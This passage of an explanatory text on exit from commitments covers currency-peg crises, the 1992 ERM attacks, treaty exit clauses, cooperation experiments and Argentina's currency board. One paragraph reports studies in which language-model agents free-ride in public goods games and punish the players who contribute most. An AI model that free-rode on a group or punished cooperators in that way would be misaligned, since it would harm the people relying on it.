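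War may also have made a good trigger because expecting a war rarely causes one, whereas expecting a devaluation can raise unemployment until the government has good reason to devalue. War was still an imperfect trigger, since the suspension of 1797 came after frightened people had drained the Bank's gold.

A government that tries to dispel such doubts by proving its toughness can make them worse, as Drazen and Masson (1994) show in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*. In their model, the government keeps its exchange rate fixed in good times but devalues if unemployment gets too high. Holding the rate through a bad year suggests that the government is determined, but it also leaves more people out of work. If unemployment is slow to fall, the government starts the next year closer to the point at which it would devalue.

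In the inflation example, a trusted government that faces a penalty of 3 for breaking the rule resists the normal temptation of 1.33. If defending the rule last year has lowered this year's output by 3, the temptation rises to 4.08 and the government gives in. Investors may therefore sell the currency even when they believe the finance minister is determined to keep the rule.

Drazen and Masson found evidence against the common assumption that every year a government endures under a peg makes the peg more believable. They used the gap between French and German interest rates, which should widen when investors think a devaluation of the franc is more likely. The test covers only one pair of countries.

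### Exit clauses in treaties

Treaties often include a broader exception, the right to leave altogether. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found such clauses to be pervasive. A departing state usually has to give notice but doesn't have to show an emergency, and it makes no promise to return. It is puzzling that founders include this right, because a state that wants its partners to trust it might be expected to refuse it.

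Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans propose in *Insuring the weak* that exit clauses protect states that expect to lose votes. An organisation can change its policies after a state joins. A state with a veto can block changes that hurt it, but a state that others can outvote needs some other protection.

Suppose a weak state gains 10 from membership and would lose 4 by breaking the treaty to leave. The majority can then adopt policies that set the state back by up to 14 before it leaves, making it 4 worse off than if it had never joined. If the state could leave freely, the majority could impose losses of only 10, and if it had a veto, none. The loss from leaving makes a state's promise believable, but it also determines how badly the other members can treat that state. A weak state that foresees this will refuse to join without a free right to leave or a veto, and the powerful states would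 rather offer the exit right.

Daßler and colleagues examined 264 organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. The share with an exit clause rose with the risk of losing votes:

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 (41%) |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 (57%) |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 (77%) |

After accounting for factors such as subject area and differences in members' power, the estimated probability of an exit clause is about 40 percent when decisions require unanimity and almost 70 percent otherwise. If founders wanted exit clauses only as protection against uncertainty, the voting rule should make little difference.

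The IMF gives larger members more votes, but its founding treaty lets members withdraw. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes an adviser to the US State Department who thought that small nations' ability to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large ones. Eastern European countries sought a right to leave the EU for a similar reason, which led to Article 50.

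The statistics show an association between voting rules and exit clauses but cannot establish that the rules cause the clauses, since founders choose both at once. They also fail to support the model's prediction that founders will omit exit rights when members would be strongly tempted to break their promises. Organisations with enforcement powers, the study's proxy for this commitment problem, were about as likely as others to have an exit clause. Investment treaties may fit the prediction better, since Huikuri and Shim (2024) argue in *Never Let Me Go* that the strictness of their exit clauses depends partly on how severe the commitment problem is.

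In the model, states never use a free exit right, because the majority always stops just short of driving them out. Real governments misjudge each other, and some do leave. The United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) finds that withdrawal is often a last attempt to negotiate change after a state has failed to get it from inside.

A state can also use an exit right to escape a judgment it deserves. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, limits this danger by requiring a year's notice and letting existing cases continue after a state withdraws. However, a state can leave at once if the members adopt an amendment it opposed.

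## Speculative attacks on commitments that can be abandoned

A state leaving a treaty usually has to give notice, but a government abandoning a fixed exchange rate gives none, because anyone who heard about it in advance would sell the currency first. People who hold the currency have to guess, and if enough of them expect the government to abandon the rate, they all sell at once, which is called a *speculative attack*. Economists disagree about whether an attack only brings forward a collapse that was coming anyway, or can also destroy a fixed rate that would have lasted.

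### Running out of reserves

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, studied a central bank that defends a currency peg while its reserves gradually drain. In the standard story, the government spends more than it collects in taxes and the central bank prints the difference. People don't want to hold the extra money, so they exchange it for the bank's foreign currency. The peg is bound to end, and it does so in a sudden attack, usually well before the gradual drain would have emptied the reserves.

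Robert Flood and Peter Garber explained the timing of an attack in 1984 with the *shadow exchange rate*, the rate at which the currency would trade if the central bank had lost all its reserves and let it float. Suppose people hold 100 billion in local money, backed half by reserves and half by the central bank's loans to the government. The loans grow by 10 percent a year and reserves fall by the same amount, so reserves would run out after about seven years. But once the currency floated, it would lose about 10 percent of its value each year, and people would want to hold less of it, say 82 billion. The attack therefore comes after about five years, when reserves are down to 18 billion. In one day, people exchange the 18 billion in local money they no longer want for all the remaining reserves.

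If speculators attacked a year earlier, too little local money would be left in circulation, so the currency would rise when it floated and they would take a loss. If they waited a year longer, too much would be left and the currency would drop at once, giving a quick profit to anyone who had bought reserves just before. Speculators would then try to buy slightly earlier than one another until the profit disappeared.

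In this model, speculators determine only when the fixed exchange rate collapses. The government causes the collapse by printing money too fast to maintain the rate it promised.

### When the government has a choice

Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, objected that governments rarely have to abandon a peg because their reserves run out. They can borrow more reserves, raise interest rates, cut their budget deficits or restrict the movement of money abroad. These measures do harm, especially when unemployment is high, and some of that harm comes from the attack. A government therefore compares the harm of defending the peg with the harm of leaving it.

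In the earlier inflation example, with k at 4, the temptation to abandon the promise is 1.33 if people trust the government, and 3 if they expect it to leave and inflation to return to 2 percent. If the exit cost is 2, the government's total losses are:

| | Government keeps the peg | Government leaves |
|---|---|---|
| People expect it to keep the peg | 4 | 4.67 |
| People expect it to leave | 9 | 8 |

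When the exit cost is between 1.33 and 3, a trusted government does better by staying and a distrusted one does better by leaving, so the government does whatever people expect. Below 1.33, even a trusted government would leave, and above 3, even a distrusted one would stay. With an exit cost of 2, the government loses 4 if people trust it and 8 if they don't, although the economy is the same in both cases.

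A recession makes more pegs vulnerable. If a recession raises k to 6, the range of exit costs at which either belief can prove right rises to between 3 and 6.75. A government with an exit cost of 5 would be safe from attack in normal times but not in this recession, even though it would keep the peg if people trusted it to. If k reached 8, the government would abandon the peg whatever people believed.

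In another of Obstfeld's models, lenders who expect a devaluation demand higher interest on government debt. A government that has to refinance a lot of short-term debt at those rates ends up owing so much that it devalues to reduce the debt's real value. Borrowing for longer terms protects it, since less debt comes due during a scare. Borrowing heavily in foreign currency would also protect it, but borrowing only a little in foreign currency can make things worse. The government still wants to devalue, and with less local-currency debt to shrink, it may devalue by more.

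Krugman had doubted that crises could be self-fulfilling, but after the Asian crisis he conceded in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999), "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right." Economists often call the models that followed the Asian crisis the third generation. Many of these models concern companies that have borrowed in foreign currency, because a devaluation raises their debts and can bankrupt them.

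### Why slightly different information matters

If two outcomes are possible, the theory can't predict which will happen. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, traced this problem to the assumption that all speculators know exactly how strong the economy is and know that everyone else knows it too.

Their model has three zones. In the weakest economies, the government abandons the peg even if nobody sells the currency. In the strongest, the currency would fall too little for an attack to be profitable. In between, the peg is "ripe for attack" and, with perfect information, could either survive or collapse.

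Morris and Shin then gave each speculator a slightly different estimate of the economy's strength. Suppose the economy has a score from 0 to 100, the peg is hopeless below 20, and each estimate is wrong by at most 1. A speculator with an estimate of 22 knows that the peg isn't hopeless. But the true score could be 21, and someone else could have an estimate of 20 and fear that the peg is hopeless. A speculator with an estimate of 24 knows that everyone else knows the peg isn't hopeless, but can't be sure that everyone else knows that everyone knows it.

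These doubts are enough to determine the outcome. Speculators with the lowest estimates sell because the peg may be hopeless. Those with slightly higher estimates expect them to sell, so they have a reason to sell too, and so on up the scale. Similar reasoning applies from the strongest economies downward, starting where nobody sells. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same score, below which an attack always succeeds and above which the peg always survives.

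When the estimates are very precise, a speculator at this threshold thinks the peg has an even chance of collapsing. Selling is worthwhile only if half the expected fall in the currency covers the cost of betting against it. If the bet costs 2 percent, the attack comes when the currency would fall by at least 4 percent. With perfect information, any fall of more than 2 percent could make an attack possible. A tax on currency trading would lower the threshold score and so protect some pegs, though Morris and Shin expect it to do little where a collapse would be most severe.

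They also recommend prominent public announcements, which let everyone know that everyone else has heard the same news. But in their model, shared knowledge makes both outcomes possible again in the middle zone, so an announcement would also have to convince people that others won't sell. The model assumes that everyone decides once, at the same moment, whereas real traders watch prices and react to each other throughout an attack.

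### Europe in 1992 and 1993

Britain joined the EMS's Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which kept currencies within set bands around agreed rates, in October 1990. Inflation fell, and the government could cut interest rates from 15 to 10 percent. But Germany was keeping its rates high to control inflation after reunification. Britain was in recession and wanted lower rates, but could not cut them further without weakening the pound.

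The attack followed doubts about European monetary union. On 2 June 1992, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the plan for the union, and France was due to vote on the treaty on 20 September. Italy devalued the lira by 7 percent on the weekend before the pound's collapse. Then reports emerged that Bundesbank president Helmut Schlesinger thought a wider realignment would have been better. According to The Independent's *The Sterling Crisis*, the pound traded overnight below its ERM floor of 2.7780 marks.

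On 16 September, later known as Black Wednesday, the Bank of England began buying large amounts of sterling at 8 a.m. The government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent and then announced a rise to 15, but the pound stayed at its floor. According to MoneyWeek's *16 September 1992*, Britain announced at 7.40 p.m. that it had suspended its membership, and by the next day the interest rate was back at 10 percent. Naef, in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, used the Bank's archives to show that it spent $22 billion of reserves that day. The net loss was only about $4.9 billion, because the Bank still had the pounds it had bought.

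The higher interest rates failed partly because traders expected a devaluation so soon. An extra 5 percentage points a year costs someone betting against a currency only about 0.1 percent a week, which is trivial if the currency may fall 7 percent by Monday. Traders also doubted that the rates would last. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) says a rise was unlikely to look credible because it was "so clearly at odds with the needs of the domestic economy". Many British homeowners would have had to pay more on their mortgages during a recession.

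Naef found little sign in the Bank of England's records that the attack was coming. The Bank's dealers reported on 8 September that sterling was "not under great pressure", and an index combining exchange rates, interest rates and intervention stayed low until a few days before the collapse. The Bank's published account, however, describes calls for devaluation in July and growing pressure over the summer. Both are probably right, because the conflict between Britain's needs and German interest rates had been visible for months, but most of the selling came suddenly, which fits Obstfeld's theory.

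Interest on sterling deposits did not compensate investors for the devaluation. Obstfeld calculated that a German who kept money in one-month sterling deposits from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.67 percent a year in marks, compared with 9.56 percent at home. This suggests that investors had thought a devaluation unlikely, though they could have judged the odds correctly and been unlucky.

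Sweden is the clearest evidence that attacks are not mainly about running out of reserves. It was not in the ERM but had pegged the krona to a basket of European currencies in May 1991, partly to show it was ready to join the European Community. Its reserves were stable until early June 1992, but unemployment was rising sharply, banks were in trouble and the budget had gone from a surplus to a deficit of 7.1 percent of GDP. After Finland gave up its peg on 8 September, speculators turned to the krona. On 16 September Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent a year, or about 1.4 percent a day. A rate that high can deter speculators who expect a devaluation soon, but it also hurts banks, companies and the government.

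The September defence worked for two months, helped by an agreement among political parties to cut spending. When selling of the krona resumed in November, the Riksbank raised rates only a little. It floated the krona on 19 November, after selling more than 160 billion kronor's worth of foreign currency in six days. It had borrowed reserves and could have tried to borrow more, but Obstfeld thinks the government was no longer willing to accept the pain. Britain and Italy had already left the ERM, so abandoning the peg also did less damage to Sweden's reputation. The September defence had not made the peg safe, which fits Drazen and Masson's argument that holding on through a bad year can weaken a government's position.

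France narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, but traders attacked the franc anyway. The French central bank raised a key interest rate by 2.5 percentage points on 23 September and bought francs heavily. Germany publicly bought francs too. The Economic History Society's *A small remark with big consequences* notes that France spent about as much as Britain but recovered its reserves. Naef credits both German help and a less hesitant government.

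Germany had treated Italy differently. It spent more than $4 billion supporting the lira on 3 and 4 September, but on 12 September the Bundesbank and the finance ministry agreed to stop. They relied on a 1978 understanding, known as the Emminger letter, that the Bundesbank could refuse to intervene if doing so threatened its control of money at home. The Bundesbank, the ERM's most important enforcer, thus had its own escape clause. The franc may have got more support partly because a monetary union without Italy was easier to imagine than one without France.

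That support did not prevent another wave of selling in the summer of 1993, which led ERM governments to widen most of the bands from 2.25 to 15 percent on either side of the central rate. The franc kept its central rate, but the promise to hold it near that rate had become much weaker.

Italy's large deficits partly fit Krugman's original model, whereas Britain and Sweden fit Obstfeld's better. Morris and Shin's model is harder to test. They cite evidence that ERM currencies had been ripe for attack for at least two years, and suggest that crises begin with news that traders interpret differently. Schlesinger's reported remarks fit this description, but so would many other news stories, and nobody can observe the threshold the model predicts. The Economic History Society's article argues that Britain could have stayed in the ERM if Schlesinger had said nothing. Perhaps it could have stayed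 longer, but the recession and high German interest rates would have left it open to another attack.

### The Swiss floor

A central bank trying to stop its currency from rising can't run out of money, because it sells its own currency and can always create more. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and promised to buy unlimited foreign currency. Investors worried about the euro crisis had been buying francs, and the rising franc was hurting Swiss exporters.

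The Swiss National Bank dropped its floor under the euro without warning on 15 January 2015, and the euro fell to roughly one franc that day. By then the bank held foreign currency worth around 500 billion francs, about three-quarters of a year's Swiss GDP, so a 10 percent rise in the franc would have cost it about 50 billion francs on paper. The European Central Bank was about to begin large bond purchases, which were likely to weaken the euro and force the Swiss to buy more of it to hold the floor. The Swiss National Bank said the floor was no longer justified because the euro was falling against the dollar and pulling the franc down with it.

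The bank could have kept printing francs, so this exit was a choice of the kind Obstfeld describes. Expectations could still raise the cost of keeping the floor, because investors who suspected that the bank would abandon it had good reason to buy francs first. The more they bought, the more foreign currency the bank had to hold and the more it stood to lose by leaving later.

Three days before the exit, the bank's vice-president called the floor a cornerstone of its policy. Officials have to give such assurances whether or not they are about to leave, since admitting doubt would start a rush. People who rely on a peg therefore learn little from them, even when they are sincere.

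### The effect of being able to leave

When people know a government can abandon a promise, they take precautions even while the government is keeping it. Workers ask for higher pay, lenders charge more interest, and savers move their money, as Argentine depositors did in 2001. Together, these precautions make the promise more expensive to keep.

This can become an attack only if people can get out quickly and their leaving hurts the government. A trader can sell pounds in seconds, but a mining company that fears expropriation can't move its mine. Doubts about a government's promises to foreign investors are therefore more likely to discourage new mines than to cause an attack.

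A higher exit cost can prevent some attacks. Obstfeld argues that institutions that tie a government's hands can rule out self-fulfilling ones. In the inflation example, an exit cost of 7 would prevent these even in a recession that raised k to 6. But if k reached 10, the government would gain at least 8.33 by leaving, so it would leave despite the exit cost. Raising the exit cost thus makes crises rarer but more damaging.

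These models treat the exit cost as a fixed number that everyone knows, but in Sweden it fell within weeks because other countries had left. The models also assume that no single speculator is large enough to matter. George Soros's fund, however, made about $1 billion from the pound's fall, and other traders may follow someone that large. Economists have tested the models' predictions in laboratory experiments.

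The models include even less detail about what a government does after leaving. In the inflation example, the government returns to discretion and 2 percent inflation. Britain instead adopted an inflation target in October 1992, cut interest rates further and kept inflation low. Leaving the ERM was humiliating, but it did Britain less harm than many supporters of the peg had feared, because Britain found another way to make its promise of low inflation believable.

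## Laboratory and survey experiments on commitment and exit

Morris and Shin's theory of attacks depends on what traders know about the economy and about each other, which nobody can observe in a real crisis but experimenters can control. In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona to play a simplified currency attack in groups of 15. For each decision, a computer drew a number from 10 to 90 that stood for the weakness of the economy. Each student could attack or take a safe payoff of 20 points in half of the rounds and 50 in the rest. An attack needed fewer attackers to succeed when the economy was weaker. If it succeeded, each attacker earned the number drawn, and otherwise attackers earned nothing. The instructions labelled the choices A and B and did not mention currencies.

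Everyone saw the number in 13 sessions, and in the other 12 each student saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10. When the number was public and the safe payoff was 20, attacks could in theory start anywhere between 20 and about 75. If private estimates are very precise, Morris and Shin's argument implies a single threshold in that range.

Most students did attack above some threshold and play safe below it. The average thresholds at which attacks began to succeed were:

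| Safe payoff | Attackers needed | Theory | Private estimates | Public number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fewer | 33 | 29 | 27 |
| 20 | More | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | Fewer | 60 | 53 | 52 |
| 50 | More | 64 | 55 | 53 |

The theory predicted behavior well when the safe payoff was 20. When it was 50, students brought down economies 7 to 11 points stronger than predicted. The higher safe payoff made attacking more expensive, as a tax on currency trading would, and it deterred attacks. But when an attack needed more participants to succeed, the higher payoff raised the threshold for attacking by only 11 or 12 points instead of the predicted 20.

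Public information made attacks about 3 percentage points more likely, because students who all saw the same number found it easier to coordinate. It did not make attacks less predictable, as some economists had feared it would. In the published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann and colleagues describe the differences between the conditions with and without public information as small.

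Groups facing the same rules could settle on different thresholds. In one Barcelona group that saw the public number, attacks always succeeded from about 41 upward, while in another, which played the same rounds in the same order, they always failed up to about 44. An attack at 43 would have succeeded in the first group and failed in the second, so what people had come to expect of each other mattered, as in Obstfeld's theory.

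The experiment left out the government's choice, the other half of Obstfeld's theory, because the peg fell whenever the number of attackers reached a level set by a formula. Students also decided simultaneously, whereas Yin-Wong Cheung and a colleague let participants attack at any moment. In their experiment, attacks succeeded in 233 of 344 possible cases. They succeeded more often when participants could see how much others had sold, and when one speculator was larger than the rest. Making that speculator even larger, or better informed, had no significant additional effect. These results give some support to the idea that a fund like Soros's can make an attack more likely, though its size may matter less than its presence.

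### Choosing to be punished

Other experiments test whether people will submit to punishment in the first place. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published one of the best known in 2006, and *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007) describes it in detail. The experiment used a public goods game, in which each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing.

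The 84 participants played 30 rounds. Before each round, they chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could punish or reward each other after seeing everyone's contributions. A punisher paid 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

Only 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, against 44.4 in the group without sanctions. But about 13 percent of all participants both contributed heavily and punished people who didn't. Contributions rose, and from the fifth round onward, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other group. By the last round, 93 percent had chosen the group with sanctions.

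| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average contribution, all rounds | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

The gap in the first round is partly a selection effect, since cooperative people may have been more willing to join the group with sanctions, and partly a response to the threat of punishment. People who switched groups provide better evidence that sanctions changed behaviour. They raised their contributions in about 80 percent of moves into the group with sanctions and lowered them in about 71 percent of moves out. But they chose when to move, so some may have already decided to change their behaviour.

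Some of the early reluctance seems to have come from not knowing how well sanctions would work. In a follow-up, Gürerk told new participants how an earlier group had fared. These new participants were more willing to join a group with punishment, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on punishing each other. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, a 2018 paper, found that groups also needed little costly punishment when people could move between them and agree on how much everyone should contribute.

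In these experiments the punishers were fellow players, bound by the same rules. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested something closer to an external enforcer. Its 164 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds, and in some groups the players could found an organisation that bound its members to contribute all 20 of their tokens. Each player first said whether they wanted to take part, and the organisation formed only if every volunteer then voted for it. Anyone who stayed out remained free to contribute nothing.

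In one version of the game, every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player. If three players formed an organisation, the pot held at least 60 tokens, which paid each player 24. After sharing the organisation's cost of 2 tokens, each member had about 23.3. The fourth player could keep 20 tokens and still collect 24, for a total of 44. A player who cared only about money would accept this arrangement, since each player would have only 20 tokens if nobody contributed. But when exactly three players volunteered, they formed the organisation only 23 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when all four volunteered.

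Players founded an organisation in 43 percent of the rounds in this version, and 83 percent of these organisations included everyone. Contributions averaged 10.6 tokens, against 5.0 in groups that could not found one. In a second version, each token paid 0.65 to every player, and groups founded organisations in about 60 percent of rounds. Contributions averaged 14.1 tokens, against 12.4 in groups without the option, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The option to bind each other through an organisation therefore raised contributions more when voluntary cooperation was weak.

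Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Governments may also dislike a treaty that binds them but not a rival, and the paper cites reactions to the US withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Refusing can also be a bargaining tactic, since the holdout may join next time.

The success of these organisations did not carry over to larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, ran a similar game with 308 students, keeping the gain from full cooperation the same in every group:

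| Group size | Organisation founded | Average contribution (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 6.0 |
| 8 | 15% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 11% | 2.4 |

About a fifth of players always voted against an organisation that included most of the group but not everyone. Because the volunteers had to be unanimous, one such player could block it, and larger groups were more likely to contain one. People who had stayed out were also less likely to change their minds in larger groups. A majority vote would remove the veto but would bind some players against their will, which sovereign states rarely accept.

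Astrid Dannenberg and Carlo Gallier surveyed 20 years of such experiments in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (2019). They found that nearly all the institutions improved cooperation once players adopted them, but players did not always adopt them. Cooperative people, and those who expected others to cooperate, often voted in favour, so the selection effect appears even among students choosing rules for an hour-long game.

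### Handing decisions to an artificial agent

Some experiments let people delegate their choices to software. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes collective-risk games, in which players pay into a shared fund and may all lose their remaining money if the fund misses its target. Delegating to artificial agents increased cooperation. When participants could revise their agent's strategy during the game, they kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people playing without agents. Yet most participants in the collective-risk games said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, which the review suggests may be because earnings were very unequal.

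These participants gave up less than a government does when it accepts an external enforcer. Each agent played for one person and had no power to punish anyone. A person might let an agent carry out a plan but still refuse to let it fine them for departing from that plan, especially if they could not switch the agent off.

Researchers have also run these experiments with language models instead of people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offered models a choice between groups with and without sanctions, much like Gürerk's, and found that reasoning models became free-riders. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game did not increase cooperation among the models, although it does among people. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who contributed more. Simulated players are therefore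 a poor guide to whether people would accept an enforcer. The result also shows that an artificial agent with the power to punish may punish the wrong people, though a more capable model, or one instructed to enforce a particular rule, could do better.

### Voters and withdrawal

Voters may be one reason a government finds it hard to leave an international organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, studied this in four US survey experiments, one in 2018 and three shortly before the 2020 election. In 2020 they told respondents that international organisations can be useful but sometimes fall short, and asked what the country should do about imperfect ones. Sixty-five percent preferred to stay and 35 percent to withdraw.

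Two of the experiments asked people to choose between hypothetical presidential candidates for 2028. The candidates differed at random in such things as sex, race, experience and whether they wanted to leave an imperfect organisation. Supporting withdrawal raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 5 percentage points among Republicans, but lowered it by 6 to 10 points among Democrats and by 4 or 5 among independents. Across all respondents, the effect was negative in one experiment and close to zero in the other. How much leaving hurts a leader politically therefore depends on whose votes the leader needs, and a politician who relies on Republican voters might even gain from it.

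The other two experiments tested whether giving a justification increases support for withdrawal. In 2018, 12 percent of respondents who read no justification supported leaving an unnamed economic organisation. Support was 25 percent among those who read that the organisation had harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much.

In a 2020 survey experiment, respondents read a speech by a candidate who boasted of having left several organisations, including NATO. When the candidate added that these organisations did not advance US national interests, approval of the withdrawals and willingness to vote for the candidate rose by about 6 percent, mostly among independents. Other respondents read a deliberately weak reason, that the organisations' headquarters needed to move. This raised both measures by somewhat less, but the difference between the two reasons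 could be due to chance. Voters may therefore respond to almost any reason, and the appeal to national interests may add little.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest several reasons why so many people preferred to stay. Voters may not want to waste what the country has already invested, may prefer whatever arrangement exists, or may feel loyal to an organisation and hope to improve it from within. The experiments did not test these explanations. Respondents may also have thought that membership was worth having despite its faults.

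Leaders can weaken this preference by acting against it. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports evidence from the United States and Argentina that signals of withdrawal reduce public support for the Paris climate agreement, especially among the leader's own supporters. A government that announces an exit may therefore face less punishment from voters than it expected.

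Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and most of the questions concerned organisations in general. The surveys therefore provide little evidence of how voters would react to leaving a court that had just ruled against their country, or a currency arrangement in which they held their savings.

### Small stakes and perfect enforcement

Participants in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment earned an average of about €24 for two hours. Governments usually abandon a commitment when keeping it has become very painful, and an ethical experiment cannot inflict that kind of pain.

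The commitments were also short. Gürerk's participants could leave after every round at no cost, and Kosfeld and colleagues' organisations lasted for one round. Nobody had to live for years under a rule they had come to regret or one that a previous government had chosen. The experiments therefore show more about why people join than about why they stay.

Above all, the rules were always enforced. In Kosfeld and colleagues' main experiment, the software contributed members' tokens for them, so members could not break their promise. A version with 52 more participants let members break it but always punished them if they did. People learned more slowly in that version, but the results were otherwise similar. The experimenter never granted a waiver, as the IMF did for Argentina, or stopped helping a member in trouble, as the Bundesbank did with Italy in 1992. Players also could not evade the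 rules by hiding tokens or contest the experimenter's authority.

A closer test of a hard peg would bind people to a rule for many rounds, make the rule painful to keep partway through, let them pay to leave, and include an enforcer who could lose patience.

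## Argentina's currency board, 1991 to 2002

Argentina went through something close to that test. It kept its currency fixed to the dollar for almost eleven years and spent most of the last three and a half in recession. It could abandon the peg, but at a cost, and the IMF, which was lending it money to keep the peg, lost patience a month before it ended. Over the years, Argentines had also arranged their lives around the peg in ways that made leaving it far more expensive.

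### The rule and its exception

The Convertibility Law took effect on 1 April 1991. It set a maximum price for the dollar but no minimum, so the peso was free to rise. Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister at the time, used to insist that a rise was the only legal way out, and that the arrangement would end when the peso had become a strong international currency in its own right.

The reserves backing the peso could include the government's own dollar bonds. Schuler (2005) examined the legal texts in *Ignorance and Influence* and found that the 1991 law set no limit on these bonds. Later laws required true foreign reserves of at least two-thirds of the monetary base. Under that requirement, $10 billion of foreign reserves could support 15 billion pesos, compared with 10 billion under a strict currency board.

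The exception let the central bank give new pesos to banks short of cash in return for their government bonds, something a strict currency board cannot do.

### The good years

The economy grew by an average of 6.4 percent a year from 1991 to 1998, compared with 3.7 percent in Latin America as a whole, according to *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003). People also began to trust banks again, and deposits rose from 17 percent of GDP at the end of 1994 to 26 percent at the end of 1998.

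The peg was only partly responsible for this. In the same years Argentina also sold state companies, opened its economy to trade and restructured its foreign debt. Foreign investors were also sending money to developing countries generally. But de la Torre and colleagues think several of these reforms would have been politically impossible without low inflation.

The first serious threat came when Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994. Depositors feared that Argentina would be next and withdrew almost 20 percent of all deposits within a few weeks, nearly bringing down the banks and the peg. The government kept the peg and rebuilt the banking system to support it. By 1998 banks had to hold liquid reserves worth 20 percent of most deposits. Foreign banks, which Argentines expected to rescue their local branches in a crisis, increased their share of banking assets from 15 percent in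 1994 to 73 percent in 2000. A World Bank comparison in 1998 ranked Argentina's bank regulation joint second, behind Singapore's. De la Torre and colleagues estimate that by the end of the decade the banks could have lost about a third of their deposits without endangering the peg.

The economy recovered quickly, and many observers concluded that the peg could survive anything. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office points out that Argentina had also been lucky. A fairly weak dollar in the mid-1990s helped Argentine exporters, Brazil was buying more from Argentina, and foreign capital soon returned.

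### How leaving became so expensive

Lenders still charged higher interest on peso loans than on dollar loans, mainly because they thought a devaluation was possible. As the decade went on, borrowers increasingly took dollar loans to save on interest, and savers increasingly held dollars to avoid the risk.

Dollar debt was dangerous for borrowers who earned pesos. A shopkeeper with a $50,000 mortgage owed 50,000 pesos in 2001. At the late-2002 exchange rate of 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the same mortgage would have come to 170,000 pesos. Companies that sold only within Argentina owed a larger share of their debt in dollars than exporters did.

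The government could have discouraged this, for example by making banks hold extra capital against dollar loans to people who earned pesos. But such a rule would have suggested that the government expected a devaluation. It avoided borrowing in pesos at home partly for the same reason, since paying the higher interest rate on peso debt would have looked like insurance in case it abandoned the peg. It also let privatized utilities set their tariffs in dollars, to reassure owners who did not fully trust the peg.

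One safety rule may have encouraged dollar lending. Banks had to hold more capital against loans with high interest rates, on the theory that these were riskier. Peso loans had higher rates because of the devaluation risk, so banks often had to hold more capital against them than against dollar loans, although a devaluation would have hurt dollar borrowers much more.

De la Torre and colleagues compare this to a gambler who keeps doubling the bet. Each new dollar contract made devaluation more destructive. In calm periods, that made it easier to believe that no government would devalue. In a scare, it made people more anxious, because they had more to lose if the peg failed. So the gap between peso and dollar interest rates fell very low in good times and shot up in bad ones.

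Argentina's exit cost accumulated across a vast number of private contracts, unlike the fixed cost assumed in models of currency attacks. The government could not try to reduce it without casting doubt on the peg. It also faced little political pressure to try, because the peg was so popular by the 1999 presidential election that even the main opposition party promised to keep it.

### The trap after 1998

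Russia defaulted in August 1998, and foreign lending to Latin America fell sharply. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued in January 1999. The dollar was also rising against the euro and taking the peso up with it. Argentina needed to make its goods cheaper relative to foreign goods, but with the exchange rate fixed it could do so only through lower wages and prices. These fell slowly. Consumer prices dropped by 1.8 percent in 1999 and 0.7 percent in 2000, while output shrank in both years and unemployment rose above 15 percent.

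De la Torre and colleagues call Argentina's position a currency-growth-debt trap. The peso was overvalued, the economy was shrinking and the government was struggling to pay its debts, and the obvious remedy for each problem aggravated another. Devaluation would have bankrupted people with dollar debts. The government raised taxes in January 2000 to reassure lenders, but this failed, and the recession continued. Borrowing more to revive growth would have increased the debt, and by late 2000 few lenders were willing to lend.

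The exchange rate also made the debt look smaller than it was. Public debt was 51 percent of GDP at the end of 2000, which was not unusual for Latin America. But the government owed mostly dollars and collected taxes in pesos. A dollar debt worth 50 percent of GDP at one peso to the dollar is worth 75 percent at 1.5 pesos, if domestic prices stay the same. De la Torre and colleagues cite an estimate that a realistic exchange rate would have added 24 percentage points to the debt ratio in 2001.

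### Taking the system apart

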